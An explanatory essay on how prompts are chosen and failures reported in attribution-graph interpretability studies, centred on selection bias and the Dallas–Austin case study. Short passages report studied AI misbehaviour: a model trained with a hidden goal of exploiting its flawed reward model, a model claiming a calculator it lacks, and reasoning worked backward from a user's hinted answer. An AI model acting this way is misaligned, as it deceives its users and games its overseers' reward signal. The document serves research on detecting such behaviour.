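# How prompts are chosen and failures reported in attribution-graph case studies

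## How an attribution graph is made and where choice enters

An attribution graph is a diagram of how parts of a language model's computation on one prompt contribute to one output token, which is the word or piece of a word that the model produces at a single step. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a neural network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). The AI company Anthropic published the best-known version in two papers on the same day in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build the graphs and tries them mainly on a small research model with 18 layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

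Other groups have since rebuilt the tools for openly available models. By the time Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations reviewed this work on the interpretability website Neuronpedia, users of the site had generated more than 7,000 graphs. A paper has room for only a few, and how its authors choose them affects what a reader may conclude. The way researchers build a graph determines where they can make choices.

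### From the model to the graph

Ameisen and colleagues use an invented organisation to explain how an attribution graph is made. They gave the 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". That completion is a single token in the model's vocabulary, so one graph covers the whole answer.

A model of this kind is built from two types of layers. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each position. The neurons in the MLP layers are hard to interpret because a single neuron typically responds to many unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLP layers using parts that are easier to interpret. These parts, called features, often stand for something a person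 can name, such as the word "digital", and only a few are active at a time. Training penalises the transcoder both for reproducing the MLP outputs badly and for using many features at once. The transcoder is called "cross-layer" because each feature takes its input at one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The largest transcoder for the small model had 10 million features, with about 88 active at an average token.

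Putting the transcoder in place of the MLP layers gives the replacement model. It is a rough copy. On a varied set of ordinary text passages, the best version for the 18-layer model agreed with the original about the most likely next token half the time. (The test left out tokens that the original got wrong and tokens that it predicted with more than 80% confidence, so it was not an easy one.)

For any single prompt, researchers can close the gap by measuring what the transcoder failed to reproduce at each layer and adding it back as a fixed quantity. These quantities appear in the graph as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no inputs and no interpretable meaning. The researchers also freeze the attention patterns, the numbers that determine how much each position draws on earlier ones, at the values the original model computed for that prompt. The resulting local replacement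 model produces exactly the same output as the original. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that this match holds only for the given input, because the error terms are specific to it. Even on that input, the two models may compute the output in different ways. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a curve near one point and departs from it further away.

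Because the method freezes attention patterns, the graph shows what information moves from one position to another but doesn't explain why it moves. In the acronym graph, the word "National" has almost no influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word instead helps shape the attention patterns, which their method could not explain. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

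Freezing makes the direct effects between features linear, so the strength of an edge is the source feature's activity times a weight. The nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate outputs. The edges into a feature add up to its total input.

### Making the graph readable

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. A pruning algorithm ranks the nodes by their influence on the output along all paths, keeps those that account for roughly 80% of that influence, and then prunes the edges. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the number of edges by a factor of about 500. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary and say they set them by hand to preserve important paths while keeping the graph to a manageable size.

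The threshold considerably changes a graph's size and completeness. For a similar prompt about an "International Advanced Security Group", the default threshold leaves 55 nodes, while a threshold of 0.95 leaves 236. The completeness score, which measures the share of the important nodes' input that the surviving features account for, is 0.70 in the smaller graph and 0.87 in the larger. Some later work also cuts earlier in the process. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* computes edges only for the 7,500 most influential features, partly because bigger graphs are hard to fit in memory.

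Those acronym prompts are very short. More generally, a graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges after pruning, too many to take in at once. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that, when the method works, a trained reader can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, though checking it takes longer.

The reader of a graph labels each feature by looking at passages of text in which it is active, then merges related features into supernodes, the boxes in the published diagram. In the acronym graph, three features respond to the word "digital" in different spellings and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, so the reader merges the three into one supernode. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered the range of groupings they needed. *Automated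 Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has since proposed a clustering technique to reduce the labour, though in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) human experts still derive the final circuit from the graph.

The finished diagram for "DAG" has three main paths. They start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", run through features that promote the first letter of each word in the correct position, and meet at features that promote "DAG" as a whole. Other features indicate that the text is in the middle of an acronym and that the N is already there.

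An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it with interventions, in which they change the activity of a group of features in the original model and see whether the predicted effects occur. Ameisen and colleagues set the features in each group to the negative of their original values. Inhibiting "Digital" and "Analytics" separately each affected the group that promotes "DA", as expected from the graph.

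Such a test is weaker than it sounds because attention is also frozen during the intervention. The direct effect of one feature on the next is therefore almost certain to match the graph, and only the effects further along the chain are informative. The researchers also chose, for each box, the range of layers that suppressed the output most. One box, for the letter A in second place, had only a minor effect on the output until they inhibited it five times as strongly. In a broader and more reassuring check across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in turn and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence the graph assigned to one feature over another and the effect they measured.

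### The points of selection

Once a researcher has settled on a prompt, a token and a set of thresholds, software does the computing and the pruning. The remaining decisions are matters of judgement, and they come in this order:

1. The behaviour to study. Ameisen and colleagues say that they concentrated on cases in which attention patterns are not the crux, since frozen attention would otherwise hide the interesting step.

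2. The prompt that represents the behaviour. The "DAG" prompt comes from a collection that Ameisen and colleagues describe as curated and designed to exercise basic capabilities. Their appendix also prints some randomly sampled passages from the 260 they used for numerical evaluation, so both ways of obtaining prompts stand side by side in the same paper.

3. The output token to trace. The acronym leaves no choice here. An answer of several sentences contains many tokens, and each would have its own graph.

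4. The graphs to keep. After some time with a graph, the researcher either has an explanation worth testing or gives up on it. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

5. The paths to draw. A diagram shows a fraction of the pruned graph. Ameisen and colleagues often leave out parts that are necessary but dull, such as features that merely register that a prompt is a maths problem, and they deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour the remaining paths explain. For the interactive graphs in the companion paper, Lindsey and colleagues tagged certain nodes of interest so that an extra round of pruning would retain them.

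6. The graphs to publish. A graph that the researcher has understood may become a case study with its own diagram, or a link in an appendix, or nothing at all.

The discussion below covers how researchers choose prompts and which graphs they keep. How they draw paths is also open to criticism, but a reader who doubts a box in a diagram can open the interactive graph and inspect the features inside it. Readers can't examine a prompt that the researchers tried and dropped unless the researchers report it.

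### Existence proofs and prevalence claims

Whether an unreported failure matters depends on the claim. An existence proof is evidence that a mechanism operates in at least one case, as in "the model completed this acronym by combining the first letters of three words." A prevalence claim concerns how often the mechanism operates across a stated class of prompts, as in "the model usually completes acronyms this way." A writer can easily move from the first kind of claim to the second, and a present-tense sentence can express either.

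One prompt is enough to show that a mechanism exists, however the researchers found it, provided that interventions in the original model support the graph. But someone who tries a hundred prompts and keeps the one with the best test result may be keeping a fluke. It helps to fix the interpretation before testing it, and Lindsey and colleagues state that they chose their feature labels and groupings before they measured the results of interventions.

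A prevalence claim needs much more. Researchers have to define the class of prompts (acronyms of invented four-word names, for instance), sample from it without regard to how the graphs turn out, and decide in advance what counts as finding the mechanism. They then have to report every prompt in the sample, including those whose graphs made no sense. Even then, a graph without the expected path may mean that the model worked in some other way, or only that the transcoder lacks the relevant features. The method's success rate, meaning the share of prompts for which it yields an explanation that meets a stated standard, is therefore a different quantity from the prevalence of any mechanism in the model.

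A graph for one prompt cannot supply this evidence by itself, partly because of how it is made. Its error nodes and frozen attention patterns are specific to that prompt, and changing one word may change both, along with the set of active features. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues call the graphs "execution traces" in their Neuronpedia review. The graphs can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. Lindsey and colleagues add that general findings often come from studying many related prompts together.

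A reader also cannot assume that supernodes with the same label match exactly from one graph to the next. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, as a general feature for saying "during" would be, but found none. Deciding whether two graphs show the same mechanism therefore takes further work.

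A single success shows only that the mechanism operates at some rate above zero. If the researchers also picked the prompt because its graph was readable, the published diagram would look the same whether the mechanism operates in one acronym out of a hundred or in nearly all of them. The graph for the "International Advanced Security Group" might add a second case, but it comes from the same curated collection and doesn't show how often the mechanism operates. Lindsey and colleagues present their case studies as existence proofs. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate beyond their examples but say they cannot guarantee it.

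## "About a quarter of the prompts": what the 2025 papers disclose

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* presents ten case studies. Before the first, Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this figure is hard to quantify precisely. They describe the highlighted examples as success cases and as "undoubtedly a biased sample", shaped by the limitations of their tools. Near the end, they add that in many other cases they could not satisfactorily describe the mechanism.

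Readers therefore learn in the introduction that about three in four prompts led to nothing the researchers found satisfying. That is a substantial admission, but it is the paper's only overall success rate, and it comes without the details needed to interpret it.

### What the figure leaves out

The most obvious gap is the number of prompts. A quarter could mean 5 out of 20 or 250 out of 1,000, and the uncertainty is very different in the two cases. One standard way to express that uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For an observed share *p* in *n* trials, it runs between the two values of

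(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. As a hypothetical example, suppose the researchers had succeeded with 5 prompts out of 20. The interval would run from about 11% to 47%, which fits a method that works on one prompt in nine as well as one that works on nearly half. With 25 successes in 100, it would narrow to about 18% to 34%.

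Even these ranges are generous, because the formula assumes that the prompts are a random draw from some larger class. Lindsey and colleagues do not explain how they obtained the prompts they tried. If they thought them up one by one, an exact count would describe only those prompts. They also do not make clear what counted as one prompt. A researcher who tries four wordings of a question and gets a legible graph only from the last has one success in one attempt or one in four, depending on whether each wording counts as a separate prompt.

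The paper doesn't specify who judged whether an insight was satisfying, or by what standard. The standard can't have required a complete explanation, since the researchers write that even their successful case studies capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A graph may have counted as a success once a reader could plausibly explain it, or the explanation may also have had to be confirmed by interventions, which is a stricter standard and would give a lower success rate.

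Finally, the papers don't break this figure down by type of prompt. The method might work on most short factual questions and almost never on multi-step arithmetic, or it might work on a quarter of each. Someone deciding whether to use attribution graphs for a particular task would need to know which.

### When the method fails

Instead of rates by type, Lindsey and colleagues list six situations in which their method gives no insight:

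- The reasoning doesn't come down to one crucial token. Models often spread their reasoning over sentences or paragraphs, and it may be unclear which tokens matter most.
- The prompt is long. The researchers had not scaled the method beyond about a hundred tokens, and longer prompts can also produce more complicated graphs.
- The model takes many internal steps. Tracing loses some information at each step, the errors compound, and the graph becomes harder for a person to follow.
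- The prompt involves obscure entities or obfuscated language. The transcoder is less likely to have learned features for these, so error nodes dominate the graph.
- The question is why the model did *not* do something, such as refuse a harmful request. By default, the graph leaves out inactive features and the reasons for their inactivity.
- The output copies a word from earlier in the text. The graph then shows an edge from that word straight to the output and little else.

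This list is useful because a reader can recognise several of the situations before anyone computes a graph. But it doesn't show how often each arose or how much each contributed to the failures on three-quarters of the prompts.

If the method could not handle prompts of more than about a hundred tokens, the researchers presumably tried only short ones. The figure of about a quarter would then be weak evidence about the long documents and conversations that people often give to chat models.

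Frozen attention patterns cause failures in several of these situations. Kamath and colleagues, several of whom co-wrote the original papers, wrote four months later that the missing information about attention makes the graphs useless for many prompts. They did not give a number either.

Lindsey and colleagues say they also focused on prompts "simple enough" to avoid trouble with error nodes, but that error nodes still contribute significantly to the graphs they highlight.

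### How selection could distort the picture

The list of failures shows that the readable quarter of graphs is not a random sample. Whether a person can read a graph depends partly on what the model is doing. A computation with two steps and familiar entities is easier to trace than one with eight steps and obscure entities, so a set of readable graphs will contain too many short computations about familiar entities. Leaving out the unreadable graphs therefore distorts the picture of what the model does, whereas leaving out graphs at random would only make it less precise.

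A second hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that some mechanism operates on 30% of prompts. Researchers can read 60% of the graphs in which it operates, because it leaves a clear trail, but only 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 prompts, the results would be:

| | Prompts | Readable graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism operates | 300 | 180 |
| Mechanism does not operate | 700 | 70 |
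| Total | 1,000 | 250 |

The researchers could truthfully report insight for a quarter of their prompts. But the mechanism would appear in 180 of the 250 readable graphs (72%), so anyone who generalised from those graphs would overestimate its frequency by more than a factor of two.

The error could also go the other way. Suppose the mechanism depends on attention, so researchers can read only 30 of the 300 graphs in which it operates, but 220 of the other 700. The overall rate is still 25%, but the mechanism appears in only 12% of readable graphs. Because the overall rate is the same in both cases, readers can't use it to tell which one applies.

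Even a full tally of the readable graphs would not show how common the mechanism is across all the prompts. In the first example, researchers who knew nothing about the 750 unreadable graphs could conclude only that the mechanism operates on between 18% and 93% of the prompts. To narrow that range, they would need another way to detect the mechanism or a good estimate of how readability varies with the mechanism's presence.

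For most of the paper, Lindsey and colleagues avoid this problem by showing that mechanisms exist without claiming that they are common. But in the introduction they write that Claude 3.5 Haiku "routinely" uses multiple intermediate reasoning steps before it answers. A collection of successes chosen partly for their simplicity can't by itself support this claim about frequency.

### Safeguards

To avoid reading too much into their graphs, Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and supernodes in advance. They also say they "endeavored" to run validation experiments only after identifying case studies of interest, which guards against choosing cases by their test results.

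These precautions give a graph a real chance of failing its test, but they do not address selection by legibility, which happens earlier. The word "endeavored" allows for exceptions, and the paper does not report how many there were, if any. It also does not say whether the researchers ever dropped a case study because its interventions went badly.

The researchers consider the effect on the model's output the most important source of validation, because some of the predicted effects on other features are bound to occur.

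The researchers changed the published graphs in two ways that make them harder to check independently. They tagged some nodes to survive pruning, so a node's presence in one of the interactive graphs is not independent evidence of its importance. They also merged the error nodes from all layers into one per token position, so a reader can still see that the transcoder missed something at a given word, but not in which layers. The researchers disclose both changes in an appendix, but they prepared the published versions after they had interpreted the graphs.

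For a more systematic evaluation, Lindsey and colleagues refer readers to the companion paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025). Its numerical checks, such as the rank correlation across 20 prompts, measure how well a graph agrees with the model. They don't measure whether a person can make sense of the graph, which is what "satisfying insight" refers to. Lindsey and colleagues consider qualitative investigations the best way to judge a method's value. They say they did not preregister hypotheses or perform a blinded comparison.

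### The ten case studies

Lindsey and colleagues disclose a good deal more about some case studies than others. The table summarises what they report about each.

| Case study | Reason given for the prompt | Rate or count reported | Failed or messy result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step fact (Dallas, Texas, Austin) | Simple example to introduce the method | None across prompts; all five reported swaps of "Texas" for another place changed the answer | A shortcut runs from "Dallas" directly to "Austin" |
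| Rhyming couplet | None for this couplet; the aim was to learn how the model writes rhymes | Planned-word features in about half the poems examined | Unclear whether the other half lack planning or the transcoder lacks the features |
| Opposite of "small" in three languages | Identical meaning in each language | 20 of 27 multilingual features active on all three prompts; 10 of 27 in all three pruned graphs | A crucial step works through attention, which the graph can't explain |
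| Addition (36+59) | Carried over from the companion paper | None for graphs | No account of how the model recognises that a text calls for addition |
| Medical diagnosis | High stakes; "textbook" symptoms | None; four prompts shown | One of the four graphs leaves the reasoning unclear |
| Unfamiliar names and hallucination | An unknown name, later contrasted with a famous one | None | Activating "unknown name" features did not cause a refusal |
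| Refusal of a harmful request | Seeing the danger takes a simple inference | None for readability; 200 further graphs used to rank features | Refusal involves several groups of features, not a single switch |
| Jailbreak (a trick that gets past a model's refusals) | Partially effective on this model | None across jailbreaks | The graph doesn't show why the model failed to refuse sooner |
| Faithfulness of written reasoning | The researchers had a clear guess about the result | None for graphs | The graph doesn't show why the model relied on the user's hint |
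| Hidden goal | Other researchers had trained the goal into the model | Main feature active on 100 of 100 chat-formatted prompts | In one example, the expected pathway was weak and others mattered more |

Only the figure for poems describes how often the researchers found a mechanism across a set of prompts they examined for it. Most of the others count features or the results of interventions. These are informative about the model, but they do not help a reader reconstruct the "about a quarter" figure.

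The last column has more in it than one might expect for cases chosen because they worked. Four of its entries show what the researchers did when a case was less tidy than they hoped, or when they knew in advance what they were looking for.

#### A diagnosis that stays unclear

The main medical prompt describes a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right abdomen. The model has to name one other symptom a doctor should ask about, and it suggests visual disturbances. In the graph, the symptoms activate features for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that the prompt never names. The preeclampsia features then activate features for other signs of the condition. When the researchers inhibited the preeclampsia features, the model suggested decreased appetite instead. That symptom fits a disorder of the bile system, the other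 diagnosis visible in the graph.

Lindsey and colleagues briefly present three more prompts. In two of them, the path again runs through a recognisable diagnosis. The third describes a 45-year-old man with fatigue, mild shortness of breath and swollen ankles, and the model proposes asking about chest pain. Features for heart failure receive input from the swollen ankles and shortness of breath, but features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart, receive only weak input from any of the symptoms. Asking about chest pain is a good way to tell the two conditions apart, but the researchers could not determine from the graph whether the model was comparing them.

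Publishing this example was useful because it shows readers a partial result. The graph shows sensible medical features leading to a sensible answer, but it leaves the most interesting question open. Readers might disagree about whether to count it in the satisfying quarter, depending on how they define success.

#### The intervention that did not cause a refusal

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku apologises and says it can find no record of him. The graph suggests that features for being unable to answer are active by default in conversations with a user, and that features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. For a famous name such as Michael Jordan, other features suppress both groups and the model answers.

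Most of the interventions supported this account. For example, activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport. But the account also implies that activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt should make the model decline to answer, and apparently this was not enough. In general, the interventions had to be very strong, compared with the features' normal activity, to produce interesting effects. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have probably found only part of the mechanism.

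They cite the failed refusal as an example of a general problem, in which the transcoder learns to reproduce the original model's outputs on the training data through a different mechanism. They add that such failures are "uncommon" across their case studies, but they give no count of interventions attempted or failed. The statement also covers only the case studies, and a prompt whose interventions mostly failed would have been less likely to become one.

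#### Two hundred prompts about harm

The refusal study began with one request for an advertisement about cleaning with bleach and ammonia. The model refused because the mixture gives off a toxic gas, although it would write an advertisement for either product alone. To find features involved in refusals more generally, the researchers generated graphs for 200 diverse harmful prompts from Sorry Bench, an existing dataset, and ranked the features by their average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused.

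This is the closest the paper comes to a systematic study of many graphs, and it supports a broader conclusion than the bleach prompt could. The averaging was automatic, so nobody had to understand each graph, and even illegible ones were included. But the paper does not explain how the researchers picked the 200 from the dataset, or how many of the graphs a person could have read.

The second omission is understandable, because at one to two hours per graph, reading all 200 would have taken 200 to 400 hours. Reading a random 20 would have taken 20 to 40 hours and given a success rate for at least one defined class of prompts.

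#### Reasoning examined with a guess in hand

The study of written reasoning compares three prompts. The first requires the square root of 0.64, and the graph shows the model taking the square root of 64 to find it, as its written steps indicate. The second requires the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't work out directly. The model writes that it used a calculator, which it doesn't have, and the graph contains no sign of a real calculation, though Lindsey and colleagues caution that their method may be missing one. The third requires the same cosine but includes an answer that the user claims to have worked out by hand. The graph shows the model working backwards from that answer to an intermediate value that would produce it.

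The researchers supported this reading with interventions and with a simpler test, in which they changed the suggested answer. The model consistently reasoned its way to the suggested answer on the cosine prompt but always found the correct answer on the square-root prompt. The simpler test is persuasive because it covers several versions of each prompt and does not depend on the transcoder.

However, Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed these prompts "with a clear guess" about the result, so their experiments do not simulate an audit in which nobody knows what to look for. A reader who expects backward reasoning may recognise it in a graph they could not otherwise interpret, so success on such prompts could overstate how often the method would work without a guess. The study shows that attribution graphs can help researchers confirm a suspicion, but it offers much less evidence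 that the graphs would help them find something they did not already suspect. The researchers see a "very significant likelihood" that their present method would miss a computation relevant to safety.

The hidden-goal study gives some evidence to the contrary. Its model had learned to seek high scores from the flawed scoring system used in its training. The researchers expected the model to represent this goal only in relevant contexts. Instead, they found a feature for the scoring system's biases that was active on all 100 short prompts in chat format, but on only one of them without that format. They evidently saw something they had not predicted, though they already knew that the model had a hidden goal and what it was.

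## The two-step fact: Dallas, Texas, Austin

The first case study in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* uses the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Austin" with 98% probability. A person would probably work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model might do something similar, or it might have memorised the ending of a similar sentence in its training data. Both would produce the same word, so the output alone can't show which process the model used.

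### The path in the graph

Lindsey and colleagues sorted the main features into six supernodes. Features for "Dallas" and, to a lesser extent, "state" activate features for Texas. Features for "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital", which makes the names of capital cities in general more likely. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups together make "Austin" more likely, both directly and through a "say Austin" group.

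The features within a group can differ considerably. Each feature in the "Texas" group responds to a different kind of text about the state. One feature in the "say Austin" group responds to landmarks in central Texas, but it belongs there because it promotes the word "Austin".

The graph also has a direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin", which skips Texas. Lindsey and colleagues call this a shortcut and conclude that it exists alongside genuine two-step reasoning. They don't report how much each route contributes to the answer. The graph is therefore evidence that a two-step path contributes to "Austin", but not that the model depends on that path.

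### What the interventions add

To test the graph against the original model, the researchers inhibited the groups one at a time, setting their activity to minus two times its normal value. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features but left "say a capital" largely unaffected. The model then divided most of its probability between Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%), so it still named a state capital, but the wrong one. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. In one test the model still answered "Austin" with a probability of 91%, so not every group in the diagram is essential to that answer.

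The contrast between "Dallas" and "capital" is informative because the two interventions had different effects, and the graph predicted both. The loss of "Austin" alone would be much weaker evidence, since many kinds of interference can stop a model from giving the correct answer. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) tried to change the answers of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, by suppressing one set of features and amplifying another. As a control, they did the same with random features, matched for number and layer. In three of the four subjects they studied, the random features suppressed the original answer *more* than the chosen ones did. But the random features rarely produced the intended new answer.

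Lindsey and colleagues also tried to produce a particular new answer. They computed a graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching path through California to Sacramento. Then they returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features from the other graph. The model answered "Sacramento". They repeated the swap with four more places:

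| City in the other prompt | Features swapped in | Strength | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento (97%) |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta (78%) |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria (92%) |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing (66%) |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople (93%) |

The first two rows are the best evidence in the case study. If the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, replacing its features for Texas should not have produced the capital of California. The swap also shows that the shortcut can be overridden, because the word "Dallas" was still in the prompt. However, the researchers pushed the "Texas" features below zero and the "California" features to twice their usual strength, so the result doesn't show how much each route contributes without intervention.

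The last three rows are less convincing. The researchers report that places other than US states needed a stronger injection, and they suggest that such features may "fit" less naturally into the mechanism active for this prompt, which is about a state. But at eight times their normal strength, features for the Byzantine Empire might promote "Constantinople" simply because the two are associated, whether or not the prompt calls for a capital. Injecting the same features into a prompt that calls for something else, such as a language or a ruler, would help to separate these explanations, but the case study doesn't include that test.

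### Why this prompt is easy to trace

Lindsey and colleagues call the prompt a "simple example" and use it to introduce ideas that recur in later case studies. That is a reasonable way to choose an introduction, but they don't say how many similar prompts they tried or whether Dallas was the first city they thought of. The swaps show that they made graphs for at least five other prompts, and all of those graphs contained the features they needed. Readers can't tell whether they also tried prompts whose graphs lacked those features.

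The prompt avoids all six situations in which the researchers say their method gives no insight. It has only about ten tokens, concerns famous places, and has a one-word answer that the model can reach in two steps.

It also helps that the intermediate step has an obvious name. Readers know to look for Texas in the graph, and will recognise it in a handful of features about different aspects of the state. If the intermediate step were less obvious, similar features might look like clutter.

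The model also answers every prompt in this case study correctly. The study therefore doesn't show what happens inside the model when it knows two facts but fails to combine them, a failure that other researchers had already found to be common.

### Two-step recall across many facts

Researchers had studied this kind of reasoning over large sets of questions before Anthropic published its graphs. They call the unstated middle term the bridge entity, which is Texas in the Dallas prompt. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) gives the example "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

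That study tested the two steps separately. For the first, the researchers converted the model's internal state into scores for words and checked whether the score for the bridge entity rose when the prompt referred to it indirectly. The score rose in about 70% of cases in the later layers. For the second step, they checked whether stronger recall of Stevie Wonder made the model's output more consistent with the information it had stored about his mother.

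If an indirect reference made no difference, the score would still rise about half the time by chance, so the 70% figure should be compared with 50%. The result therefore points to a real tendency with many exceptions, and it concerns only the first step. The Dallas graph alone gives no reason to expect so many exceptions.

A correct answer is not proof of two-step reasoning either. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) argues that a fair test must leave out questions that a model could answer without combining the two facts. It measures what it calls latent composability, which for a set of such questions is

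latent composability = (questions for which the model knows both facts and answers correctly) / (questions for which the model knows both facts).

The model must also answer without writing out the bridge entity. The denominator excludes cases where the model lacks the facts, so a low score means that it has the facts but fails to combine them.

The Dallas prompt might not qualify for such a test, because its graph contains a shortcut and the names of two large Texan cities must often appear together in text. The swap experiments still give direct evidence of the intermediate step, but these links make Dallas an awkward representative of two-step questions in general.

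Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer one explanation for the uneven performance in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They start from the observation, which they credit to Biran and colleagues (2024) among others, that models often know both facts but struggle to combine them. To rule out memorised web text, they trained a small eight-layer model from scratch on invented entities and relations. The training data included every individual fact but used only some of them in two-step chains.

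With enough training, the model learned to answer new chains made of facts that had appeared in other training chains. It later improved on chains whose *first* fact had not appeared in any training chain. When the *second* fact had not appeared in one, accuracy stayed near chance, even though the model could recall that fact on its own.

Zhang and colleagues traced the failure to the upper layers. The lower layers formed the bridge entity correctly, but the upper layers had mostly learned to turn a finished answer into output, not to look up another fact about the bridge entity. In a test similar to the California swap, they replaced the model's representation of the bridge entity with one of the same entity taken from a different fact, then checked whether the answer stayed the same. It did so more often as training progressed and accuracy on new chains improved.

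The experiment used a toy model, and commercial models are trained on far more varied text. It still shows that a model can have a working two-step path for some facts and not for others, even when it has learned them all. A graph of one success can't show which other facts have such a path. The capital of Texas is probably a favourable case, because web text must combine it with other facts very often.

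### From showcase to standard test

Since 2025, the Dallas prompt has become a standard test for new tools. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined whether researchers could trace circuits through a model's own neurons without training a transcoder. They wrote 50 questions about state capitals in the style of the Dallas prompt and gave them to the open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

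For the Dallas question, their software picked out 257 influential neurons. The researchers then hand-picked 23 with "particularly meaningful descriptions", and these fell into six groups matching the categories of the original study. They found the match striking because the model and the units of analysis both differed from the original's. Some of the match may come from the selection, since people who already know the six categories are likely to find neurons labelled "Texas" or "capital" more meaningful than the other 234.

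The interventions don't depend on the labels in the same way, and they are more persuasive. Changing the activity of any group except "state" altered the model's top answer. With "Texas" suppressed, for instance, the model named the capitals of other states. However, the researchers chose the strength of each intervention separately. They also adjusted one neuron from the "say a capital" group across the whole set of questions, which changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of them. This result describes a class of prompts, which the original case study never tried to do.

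The same four researchers then automated the interpretation. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that groups neurons by the words that activate them and the outputs they promote, then has language models write and score the labels. The researchers validated the system on the capitals questions before applying it to a jailbreak.

On the Dallas question, Llama normally answers "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a cluster labelled "capital city first token" changed the answer to "Texas", at 93.4%. Switching off the cluster "Dallas Texas" reduced "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Most of the other clusters made little difference, and "Austin" stayed above 94% in 22 of the 25 tests listed for this question.

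These results fit the original account but don't isolate its central step, because the cluster "Dallas Texas" appears to combine the city with the state. Switching it off therefore interferes with both the two-step path and any shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

An appendix gives the same tests for two more questions, with different results. Where the answer is Sacramento, switching off the cluster "Los Angeles California" left the correct answer's probability at 89.1%, only a few points below its level in most of the other tests. Where the answer is Atlanta, "Georgia" was the most likely next word in 19 of the 20 tests, often at around 63% against 34% for "Atlanta". Since most of those interventions seem to have changed very little, the model probably ranks "Georgia" first even without intervention. All three questions use the same template, and the main text shows the Dallas question, which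 gives the clearest result.

The evaluation of ADAG's labels also depends on an earlier selection, because Arora and colleagues compared automatic and human labels on neuron groups that they had picked by hand for the Dallas circuit. Each label was scored by how well another language model could use it to predict the group's behaviour. Human and automatic labels were about equally good at describing what activates a group (0.779 and 0.774 on average), and the automatic ones were better at describing its effect on the output (0.812 against 0.648). But if people chose these neurons because their descriptions made sense, the scores may be poor evidence of how well labelling works for neurons that nobody could describe.

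#### A test of the method or a repeat of the selection?

Reusing the prompt tests whether the path through Texas was an artefact of Anthropic's transcoder, since such an artefact would be unlikely to turn up again in the raw neurons of another company's model. A familiar example also helps researchers find faults in a new tool, as an engineer might check a new thermometer in boiling water.

Success on the Dallas prompt provides very little evidence about how often attribution graphs work. Researchers know what the graph should contain, and a developer whose tool can't find Texas will probably keep adjusting the tool until it does. If tools are published only after they pass this test, nearly every published tool will have passed it, whether the tool is good or bad, so a pass gives readers almost no reason to think a tool is good. Several papers that succeed on this prompt aren't independent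 successes either, because they all depend on the original choice of prompt.

According to *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, a LessWrong post, probe prompting grew partly out of several days spent annotating the "classic" Dallas graph by hand. The method groups features by their responses to a few related prompts, such as "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas". For example, one feature peaks on the word "is" in the original prompt, but across the related prompts it peaks on various small words just before "capital", which suggests that it promotes the word "capital".

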